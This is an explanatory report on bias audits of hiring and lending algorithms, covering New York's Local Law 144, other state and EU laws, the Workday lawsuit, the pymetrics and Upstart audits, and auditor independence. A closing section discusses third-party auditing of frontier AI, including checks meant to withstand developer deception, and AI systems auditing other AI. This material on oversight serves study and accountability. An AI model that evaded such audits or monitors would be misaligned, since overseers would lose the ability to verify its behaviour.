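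The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the results were posted. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which was available to help. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so the review gave no information about employers that had published none.

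The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and to review audits more thoroughly. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because resolving null compliance requires asking employers that have disclosed nothing what software they use, not just answering complaints more efficiently.

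The department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner about ten months earlier. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI plan emphasises enforcing existing laws. That could include Local Law 144, but broader enforcement does not prove that employers will face penalties under it.

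On 5 October 2026, the City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. One of them, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. The bill would reach far beyond hiring and would place a duty on sellers, who have none under Local Law 144. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, Tomkowitz (2026) objected that the bill would amount to a system of advance approval and could cover low-risk software. The Chamber would prefer to limit the duty to high-risk uses and replace approval with risk assessment and documentation.

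### Laws elsewhere

Other governments have mostly chosen not to require a yearly outside audit. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems for hiring and judging creditworthiness as high-risk, and makes their developers responsible for data quality, documentation and human oversight. But developers of these two kinds of system check their own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

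Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, also required employers, lenders and others who used high-risk systems to assess the risk of discrimination themselves. The state legislature postponed the law in 2025, before any of its duties applied.

Illinois regulates the result of a decision more directly. Since January 2026, the state has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using postcodes as a proxy for one, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions, but in June 2026 the state postponed the rules specifying how. Illinois therefore sets a standard that New York's audit law lacks, but doesn't require an audit that would help show whether an employer meets it.

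Connecticut borrowed part of New York's approach in its law SB5. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants and employees about the tools they use, including the kinds of personal data involved. Cunningham and Witt note that the law does not require bias audits but allows courts to consider an employer's testing in discrimination cases. Employers therefore have some reason to test voluntarily, and they can choose the method.

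California regulators have made clear that existing discrimination law covers automated hiring, as PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July. State legislators were then working on further requirements for testing and transparency. A separate bill, SB 947, would stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026). The bill would require human involvement in those decisions, but it wouldn't show whether the software was biased.

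### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Adverse impact, which the impact ratio measures, is also known in law as disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, including in employment and lending. Mills reports that federal officials went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

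This weakens one of the pressures that Local Law 144 depended on. The city made employers publish their ratios but left it to others to act on a bad one, most obviously the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. If the agency no longer pursues such cases, a ratio of 0.6 is less risky for an employer, and so is publishing it. An audit that finds a gap in a lender's approvals is also less likely to lead to federal action.

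However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and it does not bind state authorities or prevent applicants from suing, so an employer in Illinois still has to worry about the effects of its software. The order also leaves in place the ban on treating people differently because of race or sex, to which a paired test that varies only race or sex is directly relevant. The federal retreat therefore hurts outcome comparisons more than the method Etzioni and Li proposed. A test that varies postcodes has less legal support, since a lender can argue that it treats everyone from the same area alike.

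### The lawsuit against Workday

Lawsuits are another way to examine a hiring tool. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to many large employers. He claimed that its screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

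The case is against a vendor and includes a claim about age, whereas Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors and requires no figures on age. A plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can also ask the court to order the vendor to hand over internal records, which an auditor hired by an employer has no power to demand. But a lawsuit starts only after someone believes they have been harmed, and it moves slowly. Mills still listed the case as unresolved in October 2026, more than three years after Mobley filed it.

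## How far can an outside audit be trusted?

An outside auditor usually sees only what a vendor agrees to show. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, agreed to show a lot. Researchers who examined its code in 2020 concluded that its safeguards against bias worked. In 2026 a different team examined the software's results and found adverse impact in many of the jobs for which employers had used it.

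### The 2020 audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics asks applicants to play short online games, including a balloon-popping game that measures their risk tolerance. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the staff. The company said it tested every model under the four-fifths rule and deployed only those that passed.

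*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how researchers from Northeastern University checked this claim in a "cooperative audit". The researchers had far more than black-box access. They read the source code and the working files for seven finished models, and had the data for one of them. They confirmed that the models did not use race or gender as inputs and that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. When they fed in deliberately skewed staff data, the code flagged every resulting biased model. The software did not prevent an employee from releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

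Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before it saw the findings. The researchers published the contract and the budget and kept the final say over the text, although four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The researchers also agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They did not study whether the games predict job performance.

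Wilson and colleagues did not study what happened to real applicants. Pymetrics ran its bias test on a sample of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group. The researchers could not establish whether those players resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They took some comfort from the company's statement that it retested models after deployment, but they did not audit that process.

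### What pooling hid

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed real results from 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had already published figures that pooled all its applicants, and these met the four-fifths rule. The new data also met the rule when pooled. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

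The team then tested positions separately, because adverse impact is judged job by job under US guidelines. They left out positions where too few applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
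| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

A position counts in the table only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Without the correction, 136 positions would count for Black applicants instead of 82. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those 82 positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. Black women, whom the 2020 audit did not consider separately, sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

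Pooling can hide such gaps because opposite biases cancel out. Suppose a model for warehouse jobs recommends 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White ones, while a model for finance jobs recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White ones. Across both models, each group gets 120 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled ratio is 1.0, but the ratio in finance is 0.67. Sarah Bana described a similar case to Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, and said the team had found roughly this pattern. However, only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. Dilution probably mattered more, because about three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions without clear adverse impact, which raised the average.

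Pooling can even hide a bias that runs the same way in every job, if the groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, the model recommends Black applicants less often for both jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with a high pass rate | 400 of 500 (80%) | 558 of 900 (62%) | 0.78 |
| Job with a low pass rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
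| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 588 of 1,000 (59%) | 0.98 |

The pooled ratio looks excellent only because most of the Black applicants chose the job with the high pass rate. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's official example of an audit under Local Law 144 appears to pool data across positions and employers.

The two studies are compatible because a model can pass a test on a balanced sample of earlier players and still produce a large gap among the people who apply for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games record acts as a proxy for race, and that employers' existing staff, on whom pymetrics trains the models, may not be very diverse.

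The 2026 results also have limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect that they underestimated the problem as a result, because they could not test positions with little data. Applicants who reported their race may also differ from those who didn't. Many applicants lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force. The researchers also couldn't tell how well rejected applicants would have done the work or how employers used the recommendations. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

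The data also showed that 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict if the decisions were independent. An audit of one employer would miss this. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and employers shared 42 of its models, so the same model could score a second application using the same results.

All this depended on the vendor's goodwill. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto their findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

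### The monitor at Upstart

An audit of the lending company Upstart lasted longer and gave the auditor more influence. Upstart uses machine learning to assess loan applicants for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. This was close to the comparison Etzioni and Li had in mind. Upstart disputed the report, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model.

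The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out the terms. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, whatever the monitor found, and could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. In return, the Fund and the Center promised not to sue Upstart over discrimination on its platform while the agreement lasted. The monitor had final say over its reports, but the public versions could not give Upstart's specific results on any test.

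The monitor first looked for proxies and found no input that was likely to stand in for race, national origin or sex. But it could not examine the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, so it could not rule proxies out.

The monitor then compared outcomes. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval impact ratio for Black applicants was below the monitor's threshold of 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Because of the limits on publication, outsiders do not know how far below the threshold it was. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

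The gap did not by itself show that Upstart had broken the law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may use a model that disadvantages one group if the model serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well. The monitor therefore searched for an alternative and found one that would probably have been good enough. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead.

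The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how accurate an alternative model had to be to count as "good enough." Suppose the current model scores 90 on some measure of accuracy, though its true performance could be anywhere from 88 to 92, and an alternative that approves more Black applicants scores 89. The monitor would have Upstart adopt the alternative because 89 falls within that range. Upstart wanted to estimate the difference between the two models directly. If both are tested on the same loans, the one-point difference can be much more certain than either score, and Upstart could reject the alternative as reliably worse.

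The monitor answered that a difference can be reliable and still too small to matter. It found that the alternative predicted defaults about as well as the current model, though Upstart also needs to predict early repayment. Upstart replied that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and that the lender's testing could then become "window-dressing". This argument is strong because developers have already tuned the current model to the measure the alternative must match.

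Upstart refused this recommendation but adopted nearly all the others, including the 0.90 threshold. The monitorship ended in March 2024. Under the agreement, the advocacy groups could respond to a refusal only by withdrawing, which would free them to sue.

Upstart's independent monitor found somewhat higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, though the gaps were below its threshold, and said its method could not determine whether the company's model contained proxies. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), an Upstart executive wrongly said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities" or include variables that implicate race.

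The legal basis for the monitor's main recommendation has since weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. Some states also keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

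### Who pays, and who chooses the questions

Raji and colleagues criticise the 2020 pymetrics audit because the company helped decide what the auditors would ask. They are harsher about HireVue, another hiring vendor, which commissioned an audit from Cathy O'Neil's firm. The audit covered the documentation for a single assessment and included no independent evaluation of HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

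Evidence from other industries supports Etzioni and Li's concern about money. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Car owners tend to avoid emissions-testing stations that have failed their cars, so lenient stations attract more business. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor has weaker ties to the client but also knows less about its business.

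Payment was not the decisive problem in either case, though. Upstart paid its monitor, which still reported a gap in approvals and publicly disagreed with its client. Pymetrics paid before it knew the findings. The 2020 audit lacked data on real applicants, and a researcher paid by a foundation would have missed the same gaps if she had accepted the same scope.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that make bad practices look acceptable. It attributes this to unclear standards as much as to conflicts of interest, because without an agreed test, a company can choose one it will pass. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the period covered. In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane warns that audits can become "toothless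 reputation polishers" and can lend respectability to tools based on pseudoscience. The warning about pseudoscience applies to any audit that checks whether a hiring game treats groups equally but not whether the game measures anything relevant to the job.

Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors who break them. A similar board has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. In every system they surveyed where the audited company picks and pays its auditor, the auditor needs accreditation.

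They also suggest a national system for reporting harm, so that auditors can concentrate on products that draw repeated complaints. Complaints alone would be a poor guide, since some communities complain less than others about the same problems. Researchers who investigate without a company's permission have faced legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to academics studying its advertisements, and Instagram threatened a group of German auditors with legal action. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider giving researchers a right to data from hiring vendors, as the European Union has done for very large online platforms. That would address the weakness in their own study, which was possible only because one vendor volunteered.

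### Do companies act on the findings?

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from face analysis. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had criticised a year earlier. Their error rates in classifying the gender of darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original test had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicly naming companies had an effect, though five companies are a small sample and the three that improved knew which test to expect.

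Raji and colleagues write that NIST, the US standards institute, had tested face recognition for years without comparing results across demographic groups. It later found that some programs misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Raji and colleagues also say that outside investigations of other systems led to successful lawsuits, recalls and redesigns.

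Facebook responded less fully to a civil rights audit that it had commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. In their 2020 report, the auditors, one of them a partner at Relman Colfax, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent and attributes the weak result to the lack of any standard or mechanism that could force a change.

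A company can also use a critic's method for its own publicity. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups on a test devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. The test did not cover how Clearview had collected its photographs, which was the subject of legal complaints.

### Auditing general-purpose AI

General-purpose models are harder to audit than hiring or lending tools, where auditors know which decisions to examine. Their developers make claims about many possible uses and dangers, and much of the evidence is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes giving third parties deep access to non-public information so that they can verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system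 to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer.

Some developers have begun to grant such access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to Anthropic employees' own. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

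Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. When METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust Relman Colfax about the size of the gap at Upstart.

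AI could also do some of the auditing, as Etzioni and his father proposed in 2016. Upstart already uses a separate model to analyse gaps between groups in the lending model's results and provide feedback to shrink them. Upstart says this works well, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if the developers used the same training data or underlying model. An auditing model that shares that data or underlying model might accept their mistaken rejections as correct. The risk is smaller when software only submits paired cases or calculates impact ratios, because it then compares decisions without judging whether each one is right.
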